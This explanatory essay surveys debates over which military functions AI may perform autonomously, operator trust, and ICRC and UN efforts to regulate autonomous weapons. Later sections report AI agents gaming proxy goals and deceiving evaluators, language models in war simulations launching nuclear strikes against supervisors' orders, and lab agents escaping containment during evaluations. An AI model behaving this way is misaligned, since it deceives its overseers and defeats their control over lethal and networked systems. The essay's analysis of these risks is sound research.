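# Limits on which military functions AI may perform autonomously, and how operators perceive such systems

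## Military functions, degrees of autonomy, and what operators' trust means

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need a person's judgment, such as searching regulations, forecasting repairs or picking out tanks in a drone's video. Much of this software only advises, but some can complete a task without a person acting at the time, which makes it autonomous for that task. States, soldiers and humanitarian organisations disagree about which tasks AI should be allowed to perform autonomously. One recurring proposal is to limit autonomy to support work such as logistics (the supply, movement and upkeep of forces). Operators matter to this dispute because they can waste a good system by ignoring it or increase the harm from a faulty one by following it blindly.

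Annett and Giordano (2025) object to the common practice of calling a whole machine autonomous. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, they argue that a system may have autonomy in particular functions without being autonomous as a whole, and that people who use the word should specify which functions they mean, within what limits, and how those limits work in practice. A drone that flies itself home but fires only on a pilot's command has autonomy in navigation but not in attack.

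### From the back office to the battlefield

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) give the widest recent list of military uses of AI in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They use it to argue that "military AI" should not be debated or regulated as one thing, because a fault that matters greatly in one system may not arise in another. They call their taxonomy loose and incomplete, and they infer how secret systems probably work.

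GAMECHANGER, a US Defense Department tool for office work, finds the policies that bear on a task and flags conflicts between them. The makers of Ask Sage, a commercial platform for US government staff, advertise software agents that carry out tasks by themselves. In maintenance, the US Air Force's PANDA system uses machine learning to predict which parts will need attention. In mission support, Airbus has demonstrated the refuelling of several autonomous aircraft in one operation without human control. Wood and colleagues mention autonomous resupply at the front, the use closest to the proposal about logistics, only in a footnote, citing lack of space.

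AI systems used for intelligence include Palantir's MetaConstellation, which merges satellite, radar, acoustic and social-media data, and a Primer product that translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech. Systems that recommend targets are one step closer to the use of force. According to journalists who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts, Israel's Lavender scores individuals on signs such as messaging patterns and frequent changes of address, then ranks them for possible attack. A companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets. Israel maintains that a person must approve every strike, which would make both decision support systems, meaning software that makes recommendations but leaves the decision to a person.

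*Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 uses almost the same definition. Wood and colleagues separate weapons with "last mile" autonomy from weapons that receive a broad goal and work out their own plan of attack. With "last mile" autonomy, a missile may make the final target selection within parameters set by people, or a drone may finish its attack alone after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. Fuller autonomy is being tested for air combat. The German firm Helsing had its Centaur software fly a Gripen fighter, supervised by a human aboard, against a piloted one. Swarms, in which many drones coordinate among themselves, add the problem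 that people may be unable to follow how the group reaches its decisions.

This list sorts systems by purpose, which does not determine how much each one does alone. Lavender and a self-guided missile are both used for targeting, but with Lavender a person is supposed to act between the software's output and the explosion.

### One convoy, four stages

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is the standard tool for describing degrees of autonomy, though it predates the current wave of AI. It divides the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each class can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can have a different level of automation for each.

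A supply convoy can be autonomous in gathering information, analysing it and acting on it, while a person chooses the route. Suppose a battalion at the front is running low on fuel and a depot can send driverless trucks. In the first stage, sensors in the battalion's tanks report the remaining fuel and drones photograph the roads, with no need for human involvement. In the second, software forecasts that the fuel will run out in thirty hours and ranks three possible roads by speed and risk of ambush. A logistics officer then rejects the fastest road because refugees are walking along it, and picks another. The trucks drive themselves to the battalion.

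An army could have soldiers choose a convoy's load and route while software drives the trucks, or the reverse. Both versions might be called an "AI-enabled convoy", though human judgment enters at different points. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes THAAD, a fielded US Army defence against ballistic missiles, as highly automated in collecting information, analysing it and selecting a response. Automation is low in carrying out that response, so that a person controls the launch. The paper recommends automating the collection and analysis of information as far as reliability allows, but keeping automation moderate for decisions about lethality or safety, with a person making the final choice.

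The four stages show where a person acts, and a second set of terms describes what that person can still do once the machine is running. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, published by War on the Rocks, defines a human as "in the loop" when the machine stops and waits for input before continuing, "on the loop" when it proceeds alone while someone monitors it and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene. If the trucks reach a broken bridge and halt until the officer approves a detour, she is in the loop. If they take the detour while she watches with a stop button, she is on the loop. If jamming then cuts the radio link, she is out of the loop, although neither the trucks nor their software have changed. The terms therefore describe the relationship between person and machine under particular conditions, and a system can move from one category to another during a mission.

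A weapon's autonomy has little to do with how sophisticated its software is. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen (2024) gives the example of the Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. Engineers developed them in the 1970s without AI, yet once activated they find, track and fire at anything whose speed and angle of approach fall within limits set by their operators. People supervise these guns in real time, but no one supervises the Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar of the right type and dives into it.

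Schraagen's larger claim is that no machine is autonomous without qualification. He borrows from the economist Herbert Simon, who held that people reason well only within simplified models of the world and called this bounded rationality. Bounded autonomy is the counterpart for machines. A system's capacity to keep working, to do so unaided and to govern itself is very limited compared with the variety of situations that the real world presents. Schraagen accordingly distinguishes platform autonomy, what the machine does by itself after activation, from mission autonomy, the decision about what it should do and under which constraints. The second belongs to people, often hundreds of them, who set the bounds before launch. (His term is easily confused with the "full mission autonomy" of Wood and colleagues, which means nearly the opposite.)

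Meaningful human control requires people to understand a system, supervise it and be able to stop it, well enough to answer for what it does. Much of the case for requiring such control over autonomous weapons depends on whether control before activation is enough. Eggert, a contributor to the same book as Schraagen, objects that control before activation hardly shows that a weapon needs none afterwards. Schraagen replies that if a weapon's behaviour departs from the constraints people gave it, testing should have revealed the problem. His reply relies heavily on testing, and he concedes elsewhere in the chapter that test conditions may not represent the conditions of use.

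His account also shows that "bounded" and "support" are separate restrictions, so a rule that keeps AI to bounded support work has to impose both. A bounded domain is a set of tasks with fixed limits on what the system may decide, where, for how long and with what resources. A convoy confined to one road for one night is bounded. So is a naval gun that can engage only fast objects on a certain approach, though firing it is not support work. The RCRC Conference (2022) report on autonomous weapons lists bounds of this sort that the ICRC has proposed for weapons, covering targets, duration, geographic scope, scale and situations of use. An office agent free to place orders from any account would be doing support work with hardly any bounds.

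### Which functions, and how many

Most talk of "wider" military autonomy also confuses delegating a different kind of function with delegating more functions. *Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023) summarises three dimensions of autonomy set out in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015): the command relationship between human and machine, the machine's complexity, and the type of function it automates. None of these measures how many functions an army delegates.

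If the software in the convoy's trucks also ordered spare parts, scheduled repairs and booked fuel, the convoy would have three more delegated functions, and all of them would still be support. If the army instead added only a turret that picks out attackers and shoots them, the convoy would have one more. If soldiers accept the first convoy and reject the second, the number of functions cannot be the reason, since the second has fewer.

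An experiment that compares people's reactions to a logistics system and a targeting system therefore tests whether the kind of function matters. To test whether the number of functions matters, a researcher would have to add functions while holding their kind, their stakes and the system's reliability constant. Real machines seldom allow this comparison. For example, the uncrewed aircraft being developed to fly beside piloted fighters may use AI for navigation, fuel use, target identification, weapons release and damage assessment, so they differ from a simple cargo drone in both the kind and the number of functions.

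There is still some reason to think the number of functions AI performs could matter by itself. Mayer suggests that trust builds in layers: people must trust AI to process sensor data before they can work beside autonomous vehicles, and must trust those vehicles before they accept AI help with planning a whole operation. If that is right, one bad experience at a lower layer could weaken confidence in every layer above it. But this account of how trust spreads is a conjecture, and Mayer's layers differ in kind as well as number.

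### Trust, threat and urgency

Scholars disagree about whether trust is a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour, according to Mayer, who quotes a popular definition of it as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. In *Trust in AI*, Balis and O'Neill (2022) adapt the idea to machines by keeping positive expectations of performance but dropping the goodwill that people usually look for in one another. Trust still requires some risk. In this sense, an operator's trust is a willingness to rely on a system in the expectation that it will perform as intended.

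An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability. An operator who trusts too much may show automation bias, following a machine's advice when it is wrong and contradicted by her own judgment or other evidence. One who trusts too little may show algorithm aversion, rejecting advice that she would have taken from a person or that was better than her own judgment. Mayer notes that the same operator can go directly from trusting too much to trusting too little. People tend to expect near-perfect performance from machines, and after a system makes an error they often trust it less than its reliability warrants.

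He also draws on a 2015 review by Hoff and Bashir, who divide trust in automation into three parts. Dispositional trust varies with a person's culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on factors such as workload and the risks of the task, so an officer might rely on a program to forecast engine failures but balk at similar software that proposes targets. Learned trust draws on experience, reputation and the system's record. Survey respondents who have never used a weapon can have little learned trust in it. Their answers may still matter politically, but they are weak evidence of what a trained crew would do.

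Researchers measure trust through questionnaires or by observing behaviour. A questionnaire can ask how dependable a system seems and whether the respondent would rely on it. Observation records whether people follow the advice, check it or override it. The two methods may give different results, since a soldier under orders can use a system that she rates poorly. Over-reliance is easiest to detect when the machine is wrong. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a battlefield simulation by Rovira and colleagues in which the software's recommendations were correct either 80 or 60 percent of the time. The experimenters compared participants' accuracy when the advice was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. Much lower accuracy when the advice was wrong suggests uncritical acceptance, provided that the same people would have done better without help. Knowing the software's true reliability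 also lets researchers judge whether trust is calibrated to it, which they cannot do from a questionnaire alone. According to Balis and O'Neill, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA is looking for objective measures of pilots' trust in AI during dogfights.

Perceived threat is a person's belief that the AI system itself may cause harm or escape control. It differs from low trust, since a soldier may consider a parts forecaster useless but harmless, or an armed robot dangerous because it works so well. The most direct way to measure this belief is to ask people how likely they think the system is to injure someone or exceed its orders. The question must name the AI, or people in a combat scenario may rate the enemy instead. How often people switch the system off is a less reliable measure, because they also switch off machines that are merely annoying.

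A sense of urgency is the felt need to act at once, either to carry out the system's advice or to stop the system. A rating scale can record this feeling if the question makes clear which action is meant. Response times are easy to misread as a measure of urgency. In the Rovira simulation, reliable recommendations shortened decisions about which target to engage, probably because the software had already done the comparison. Urgency also differs from time pressure, which is a property of the situation. A missile thirty seconds away imposes a deadline whether or not anyone feels hurried by the computer.

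### "Critical" functions and the dispute over limits

The ICRC uses "critical functions" narrowly. Its *Expert Meeting* report, on a gathering in March 2016, applies the term to selecting and attacking targets. The meaning is this narrow because the user of an autonomous weapon, as the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* statement explains, chooses neither the specific target nor the precise time and place at which the weapon applies force.

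Logistics is not a critical function in the ICRC's sense, though in the everyday sense it may be as critical as anything an army does. Wood and colleagues write of maintenance that equipment failure can be a matter of life and death, and a program that orders the wrong rotor blades can ground a rescue helicopter. Target recommendation is harder to classify. A person still formally selects the target, but Wood and colleagues warn that such software may let people offload that decision.

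There are three competing positions on which military functions AI should perform autonomously. The most restrictive would limit autonomous AI to logistics and other bounded support work. The second would allow autonomous weapons under set conditions. The ICRC (2026), for example, calls for a binding treaty that would prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate all others. The third would let commanders decide which functions to hand over on each mission.

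## The case for confining autonomous AI to logistics and other support work

Supporters of a limit expect AI to make mistakes both in ordering supplies and in choosing targets, so they would let it act alone only where mistakes do little harm and people have time to notice them. If software orders the wrong filters, someone can send them back, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building.

Under a strict version of this limit, armed forces would allow autonomy only in support functions, however good a system's record. Under a gradual version, they would start with support functions and extend autonomy to others as evidence of reliability built up. The two versions could permit the same systems today, but they would differ on whether a decade of faultless convoys justified using autonomous AI outside support work.

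### Who holds these views

Outright advocates of the strict version are hard to find. *A.I. Joe*, by the US advocacy group Public Citizen, comes closest. The group wants the United States to renounce autonomous weapons and support a treaty banning them, but expects many other military uses of AI to be "benign, efficiency enhancing or even lifesaving". Public Citizen considers it immoral to delegate killing to machines, so better test results would not change its position. Its ban is narrower than the strict version because it would allow AI to run offensive cyber operations or command troops. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of a scientists' group for robot arms control, has taken a similar position. According to the blog Mind Matters, he objected to machines that decide by themselves to use lethal force, but he and his fellow panellists at a scientific meeting did not seek to bar robots from all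 military work.

Annett and Giordano's proposal to grade autonomy by function comes closest to the gradual version. Systems that aggregate intelligence or classify sensor data could have more latitude, but a person would have to evaluate and approve any designation or engagement of a target. Annett and Giordano would also require live diagnostics, cutoffs that people can trigger immediately and an archive of decisions for audit. They want the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons every two or three years. They insist on human approval because, they argue, no current algorithm can judge proportionality or read intent, so their position could change if algorithms gained those abilities. But they do not mention logistics or say what record would justify giving a system more autonomy.

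Leaders of US Special Operations Command expressed a looser preference for routine uses at a conference in Tampa in May 2026, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). Sgt. Maj. Andrew Krogman, the command's top enlisted official, envisioned AI handling administrative tasks to free up operators. Melissa Johnson, its head of acquisition, wanted AI to reduce the mental workload of "mundane tasks" and to enhance operators' judgment without replacing it. Their remarks leave open how much of this work the software should do without a person.

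According to Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026), Adm. Frank Bradley, who heads the command, called for a "reality check" when discussing lethal uses. He said that very few battlefield systems, if any, yet run true AI "at the edge", meaning on the device itself. He also said that machines "can't be held accountable" and that no algorithm perfectly models a "black swan", a rare event that nobody foresaw. He promised that a human would always be in the loop when violence is delivered. White and Schogol (2026), in *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’*, add that his command tests AI tools before deploying them and, by his account, does not let computers order or carry out lethal actions.

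The Associated Press reports that Bradley can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, as long as people are confident that it will deliver violence only where they intend, so he does not hold either version of the limit. Asked about his remarks, an unnamed Pentagon official said that the department was focusing on tools that help troops identify targets and strike them faster.

Even clerical work can be closely tied to combat. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations, told Congress that month how AI "bots" had converted top-secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds so his troops could share it with drone operators during the Iran war.

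### Damage before a person regains control

Scharre (2016) gives the most useful reasoning for a limit in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, although he does not argue for one. He defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do if it failed, before a person corrected it. This depends partly on the task and its surroundings. A faulty self-driving car can do far more harm than a faulty toaster, but it is less dangerous on a closed track than in a crowded street. Damage potential also depends on how long the failure lasts before someone intervenes and how fast the system acts during that time. For weapons, Scharre adds the amount of ammunition and the area within reach.

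He compares four anti-radar weapons that could all use the same seeker and targeting algorithm. Suppose the algorithm has a flaw that makes it mistake friendly radars for enemy ones.

If a flaw makes an anti-radar weapon attack friendly radars, the possible damage rises with the weapon's freedom to act. A crew fires the HARM missile at a particular radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes, and if it hits the wrong target, the crew can hold back the next one. The Harpy, the circling munition described earlier, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to encounter a friendly radar, but it can destroy only one. Two hypothetical drones each carry several missiles. One needs a person's approval before each shot, so the person can refuse once something has gone wrong. The other doesn't, so it can go on attacking friendly radars until it runs out of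 missiles.

Scharre then multiplies by the number of identical systems in use. Copies of the same software are likely to share a flaw, whereas soldiers make different mistakes. An autonomous weapon could therefore err less often than a soldier and still cause a catastrophe if a whole fleet failed in the same way at once.

He compares weapons with other weapons. Extending the comparison to logistics also requires assuming that errors in support work usually do less harm and that people usually have longer to catch them. In a hypothetical example, one AI agent orders parts, another selects targets, and each makes one error in every 1,000 decisions.

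| | Parts-ordering agent | Target-selecting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 2,000 | 200 |
| Days before anyone detects the errors | 3 | 5 |
| Errors made by then | 6 | 1 |
| Harm per error | One truck idle for 2 days | 10 people killed |
| Total harm | 12 truck-days lost | 10 people killed |

The parts agent makes six times as many errors, yet almost any army would rather lose 12 truck-days than kill 10 people by mistake. Now suppose both agents move to an unfamiliar theatre, where the error rate rises to one in ten and nobody notices the errors any sooner. The parts agent places 600 wrong orders, which waste 1,200 truck-days. The target agent attacks 100 wrong targets and kills 1,000 people. Both totals have grown a hundredfold, but the army can reverse only the ordering errors, by returning the parts.

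The result depends heavily on the harm assigned to each error. If the wrong part is a rotor blade that fails in flight, the gap between the two agents narrows, which is one reason critics argue that logistics is also a critical function. Restricting functions is also only one way to reduce the harm. In this example, halving the time before detection halves the harm from either agent, and a person who checks every target may stop an error before it does any harm.

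Scharre would automate many routine tasks but prefers to have people in nearby vehicles approve targets. He accepts supervised autonomous defences against attacks too fast for human reactions, and he thinks that uncrewed vehicles cut off from their controllers might be allowed some limited force to defend themselves. He thinks the military need for an autonomous weapon must be "quite high" to justify the risk. His position is more cautious than current enthusiasm for such weapons, but it still allows autonomy well beyond support work.

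### Errors that people can count

Support work also makes it easier to measure how often a system fails. Errors are easy to spot because the wrong part usually won't fit, and a busy supply system handles thousands of parts a day. If an agent makes 30,000 decisions without an error, its user can be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 1 in 10,000, assuming that errors are independent and conditions stay the same. At the pace in the example above, the parts agent would reach 30,000 decisions in 15 days. The target agent would need 150 days of war, and someone would have to check whether each strike was an error.

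Mistakes may also be harder to establish after a strike than after a supply error. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that commanders may come to see the effects of an operation through the same data systems that informed the decision. They would then infer the outcome instead of observing it, and a mistaken strike could be recorded as a success. A mechanic who receives the wrong filter can see the error without relying on the software.

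Even low accident rates matter because armed forces operate on a large scale. Scharre points out that officials might reasonably regard a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces as safe. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, put the potential interactions between Patriot air-defence batteries and friendly forces in the millions. With that many interactions, such a weapon could cause hundreds of these accidents in one major campaign.

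Without frequent feedback, people have to guess how likely rare failures are, and their guesses vary widely. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The engineers were probably closer, since NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later.

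Operators can calibrate their trust in an agent against its measured error rate. A supply sergeant who learns that the agent confuses two kinds of filter can check the filter orders and let the rest through. Officers' greater trust in non-lethal uses need not reflect such knowledge, since they may simply have less to fear from a mistake. But a long run of correct orders can also make people careless. Annett and Giordano argue that as a system proves fast and consistent, its users question it less and may eventually give its reasoning more weight than their own. They present no measurements, though the pattern they describe is a familiar route to automation bias. If they are right, a reliable logistics agent would be safest where its rare errors did little harm.

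### Time to intervene

Scharre draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents may be rare but are inevitable over a long enough period when a system is complex and its parts are tightly coupled, so that one failure sets off the next before anyone can respond. Slack gives people time to interrupt that sequence. A depot with ten days of spare parts has slack, since a bad order today need not stop a truck until next week, but an air-defence crew has hardly any. Having a way to stop the machine does not necessarily help. Scharre writes that when a self-driving car is travelling at highway speed in dense traffic with an inattentive driver, its steering wheel is "merely the illusion of control".

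*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that short decision times and deference to machines turn human supervision of weapons into rubber-stamping. Critics at a Washington hearing in September made a related point about speed, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). ARI wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could obtain waivers, and defences against very fast threats would be exempt. Five seconds may be a real gain for a gun crew, but a supply officer can usually take several hours to check an order.

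Extra time helps only if people can work out what has gone wrong. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre recounts, operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A repair tag hid one indicator light, and another light had failed. Logistics officers could similarly lose days if their only information about stock came from the software that was miscounting it.

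### Failure outside training conditions

Older automatic weapons follow rules that engineers wrote, so in principle engineers can trace why one fired. A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples. ARI stresses that such a system's performance can fall sharply, and without warning, when conditions differ from those examples. A model trained on overhead images of Houston would do badly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different.

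Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues call this weakness brittleness in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), and note that changes a person would consider irrelevant can trigger it. Broad training does not necessarily cure it. Suppose developers train a weapon on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe, adjusting it after every trial. Each adjustment fits the weapon more closely to Europe, so it may underperform in the tropics even though its training data included them. Its operators may not notice, because they cannot be very sure why it makes the decisions it does, and its performance can drift after deployment.

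An AI system's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is wrong. Scharre cites an experiment in which image-recognition networks identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence, in images that people would see as static or wavy lines.

Combat is full of unfamiliar conditions, some of which the enemy creates deliberately. ARI lists corrupted training data, inputs designed to fool the model, electronic warfare and deceptive behaviour. Logistics software also has to handle unexpected changes in prices and delivery times, but suppliers rarely cause them in order to make the software fail.

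Still, brittleness alone does not justify treating support work differently from weapons. A repair forecast trained on peacetime records will meet unfamiliar kinds of wear when a war begins. Conventional software also fails in new conditions. According to Scharre, when eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the aircraft were nearly lost. Testing had missed the effect of the crossing on the software, and the failure was dangerous even though no weapon malfunctioned. Brittleness therefore favours limiting AI to logistics only when combined with the earlier premises about harm and time.

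Simmons-Edler and colleagues combine these considerations in their test for stricter oversight. A system qualifies if it depends on AI methods that carry such risks and also contributes to targeting or the use of force, even if it only provides advice. A parts forecaster might be just as brittle as a targeting model, but it would meet only the first condition. For systems that qualify, they want international standards of validation but would not require a human in the loop in every case. They reserve outright bans for AI that makes nuclear launch decisions and for "AI generals" that give orders to human soldiers. An earlier paper by Simmons-Edler and others, from 2024, went further by recommending a ban on using autonomous weapons independently of humans, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

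### What a narrow remit contains

Restricting what a system can reach also limits the damage when it fails for reasons nobody understands. This matters more as armed forces adopt agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) expects militaries to use agents within a few years for tasks from logistics and maintenance to offensive cyber operations. The article warns that the general-purpose models behind them fail in novel ways, can be hacked and manipulated, and have been shown to lie to and scheme against their users.

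Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* explains how an agent's goal can go wrong without sabotage. Developers often give an agent a measurable stand-in for what they want, and an agent that optimises the stand-in may neglect unusual cases or learn to deceive its evaluators. If an army rewarded a supply agent for the share of orders filled on time, the agent might favour easy orders and delay hard ones. An agent with a spending cap, a list of approved suppliers and no connection to weapons could still waste money and delay repairs, but one that controlled weapons and had an equally poor goal could kill people.

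Simulations give some idea of the risks of allowing AI a wider role. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models acted as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for imaginary nations. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. Xu and colleagues later tested 12 newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. A simulated war is weak evidence of how models would behave in a real one, and these models are now old, but an agent without access to missiles cannot launch them, whatever its tendencies.

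A limit therefore has to control what an agent can access. Ben Hayum's *Sovereign Agents*, from the Center for a New American Security, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in summer 2026 that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations. Ordering an agent to handle only spare parts would offer little protection if it could break into neighboring systems. Confining it to support work caps the damage it can do only if its credentials, network connections and budget enforce the restriction.

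### What evidence would justify going further

Everything so far supports starting with logistics. It does not show whether autonomy should ever go further.

One argument for the strict version is that a good record in one function is weak evidence of reliability in another. Thirty thousand correct orders for filters are very little evidence that a model can tell a tank from a tractor, especially when the tank's crew has disguised it. ARI gives a political reason to set limits early, although the limit it has in mind is a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. Restrictions become harder to impose later because weapons programmes acquire supporters and forces come to depend on the equipment they have.

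The main argument against permanently confining autonomous AI to support work is that the rule would exclude a system even after it had proved safer than the people doing the job. To identify such a system, an army would need evidence from targeting. It could have the software select targets without acting on its selections while people made the real decisions, then investigate every disagreement. ARI would require suppliers to document representative training data and known failure modes before the Pentagon awarded a contract, which would at least show an army where to look for problems.

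It is uncertain whether armed forces would then act on what they found. Scharre cites the US Navy's demanding submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, as an encouraging case, but considers it effectively impossible to hold all autonomous weapons to that standard across many military communities and countries. The navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, and then introduced SUBSAFE. By the time of a 2003 statement to Congress, it had lost only one more, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The gradual version relies on the same kind of discipline, including a willingness to withdraw autonomy from a system that is popular, already in service and failing.

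## The case for allowing autonomous weapons under set conditions

A rule that limited autonomy to support functions would forbid an automatic naval gun such as the Phalanx but permit an AI purchasing agent with access to any account. People who would instead regulate the conditions of use think the gun is easier to control. Before letting any system act alone, they would ask what it can hit, for how long, over how wide an area and whether someone can stop it, and they would approve some weapons on that basis.

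Even those who favour conditions disagree about how strict they should be. The ICRC wants a treaty with strict conditions. The Pentagon has looser ones in an internal policy, and ARI wants Congress to write minimum conditions into law.

### The Red Cross limits

In its position published on 12 May 2021, the ICRC said that an autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", a general description of what to attack. For a weapon designed to attack tanks, the profile might be a certain size, shape and heat.

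The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons outright if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects, mainly because such weapons strike indiscriminately. It would also ban autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people.

Other autonomous weapons would be legal within limits. The rules might restrict them to targets that are military by nature, such as a tank, which would exclude a bridge that matters only because an army is crossing it. Users would have to limit how long the weapons operated, over what area and on what scale, so that a person could still exercise judgment about a specific attack. The rules might also confine the weapons to places without civilians or civilian property. People would have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene or switch them off in time.

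Such limits can reduce harm without any improvement in the software. Suppose a munition designed to attack tanks mistakes one farm tractor in 200 for a tank, in a region with one tractor per square kilometre. If it searches 400 square kilometres, it will misidentify two tractors on average. If its users confine it to 20 square kilometres, the average falls to 0.1. If they choose an area that farmers have fled, leaving a single tractor behind, it falls to 0.005. A time limit also helps, since the farmers may come back. But the calculation assumes that the software's error rate is as low in use as it was in testing, which nobody can assume for an unpredictable weapon.

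Limiting when or where a weapon operates would not exempt it from the ban on targeting people, and neither would a better record than a soldier's, because the ICRC objects to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. This objection is hard to confine to weapons aimed at people, since a munition that destroys a tank usually kills the crew. The ICRC nonetheless accepts some weapons of that kind. "It's not about banning all autonomous weapon systems," ICRC official Cordula Droege said in November, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

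Civilian engineers already work under comparable rules. ICRC (2019) pointed to industry standards for factory robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars, which set strict requirements for human supervision, predictability and operating limits. These standards show that such conditions are workable, though enemies seldom try to deceive an autopilot.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that operators must understand both the weapon and the surroundings in which they use it, and that armed forces should train them for this. Contrary to Schraagen, it holds that decisions people made earlier cannot replace the operator's control during use. The article adds that some systems may have to run at human speed, which would remove one of the main reasons for buying them.

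### A naval gun and a planning agent

The limits look quite different for a weapon with one narrow task than for an AI agent with a broad one. An army might, for example, connect such an agent to a brigade's networks and tell it to keep the brigade supplied.

| | Ship's defensive gun | Harpy anti-radar munition | General-purpose planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can act on | Fast objects approaching the ship | Radars of a set type | Whatever its plan calls for |
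| Duration | While the crew leaves it on | More than two and a half hours | Until it meets its goal |
| Area | The gun's range | A wide search area | Every network it can enter |
| Scale | The ammunition loaded | One target | As many orders as it can issue |
| Supervision | The crew watches and can stop it | None after launch | Possible, if people can follow the plan |

The gun's designers could list nearly everything it might do, but nobody can do that for the planning agent, because the army bought it to work out what to do. The Harpy is less tightly bounded than the gun, although both are weapons, so a system's function alone doesn't determine how well people can contain it.

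Still, the comparison leaves out how bad each machine's mistakes would be, and an army could also restrict the purchasing agent's budget and suppliers. The example supports limiting both machines but gives no reason to think that a well-limited weapon is safer than a well-limited purchasing agent.

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, shows how a bounded weapon can fail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft. According to ARI, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The Army then had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human action. Later, a tactical director ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system automatically engaged a second friendly aircraft. The director either didn't know the order would have this effect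 or had forgotten under pressure.

Patriot followed fixed rules and could attack only airborne targets, but these restrictions did little to protect the aircrews because they were also in the air. A limit on target type works only as well as the weapon can distinguish permitted targets from everything that resembles them.

Machine learning makes that ability harder to judge in advance. ARI gives the example of Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse images. Its training images at first came only from the Middle East, and it was little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until its developers added satellite images of that country. A weapon with similar software could stay within its permitted area and time but operate over terrain unlike any in its training images. Its users would therefore need to meet a further condition, that they had tested it on terrain similar to where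 they planned to use it.

### The UN talks after November 2026

No treaty yet contains the ICRC's limits. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the general law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. But states have not agreed on rules specific to them, despite discussing such rules for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block the rest.

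In 2026, states came closer to agreeing on the content of new rules than on their legal force. On 4 September, the convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report sets out elements for a possible instrument but leaves its legal form open. Campaigners wanted the review conference, held every five years, to turn these elements into law quickly. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Brazil, Austria and five other countries also proposed opening negotiations.

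The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November with a weaker agreement. Governments will "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), but they have not committed to binding rules. The expert group can draft an instrument and recommend whether to make it a binding protocol, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

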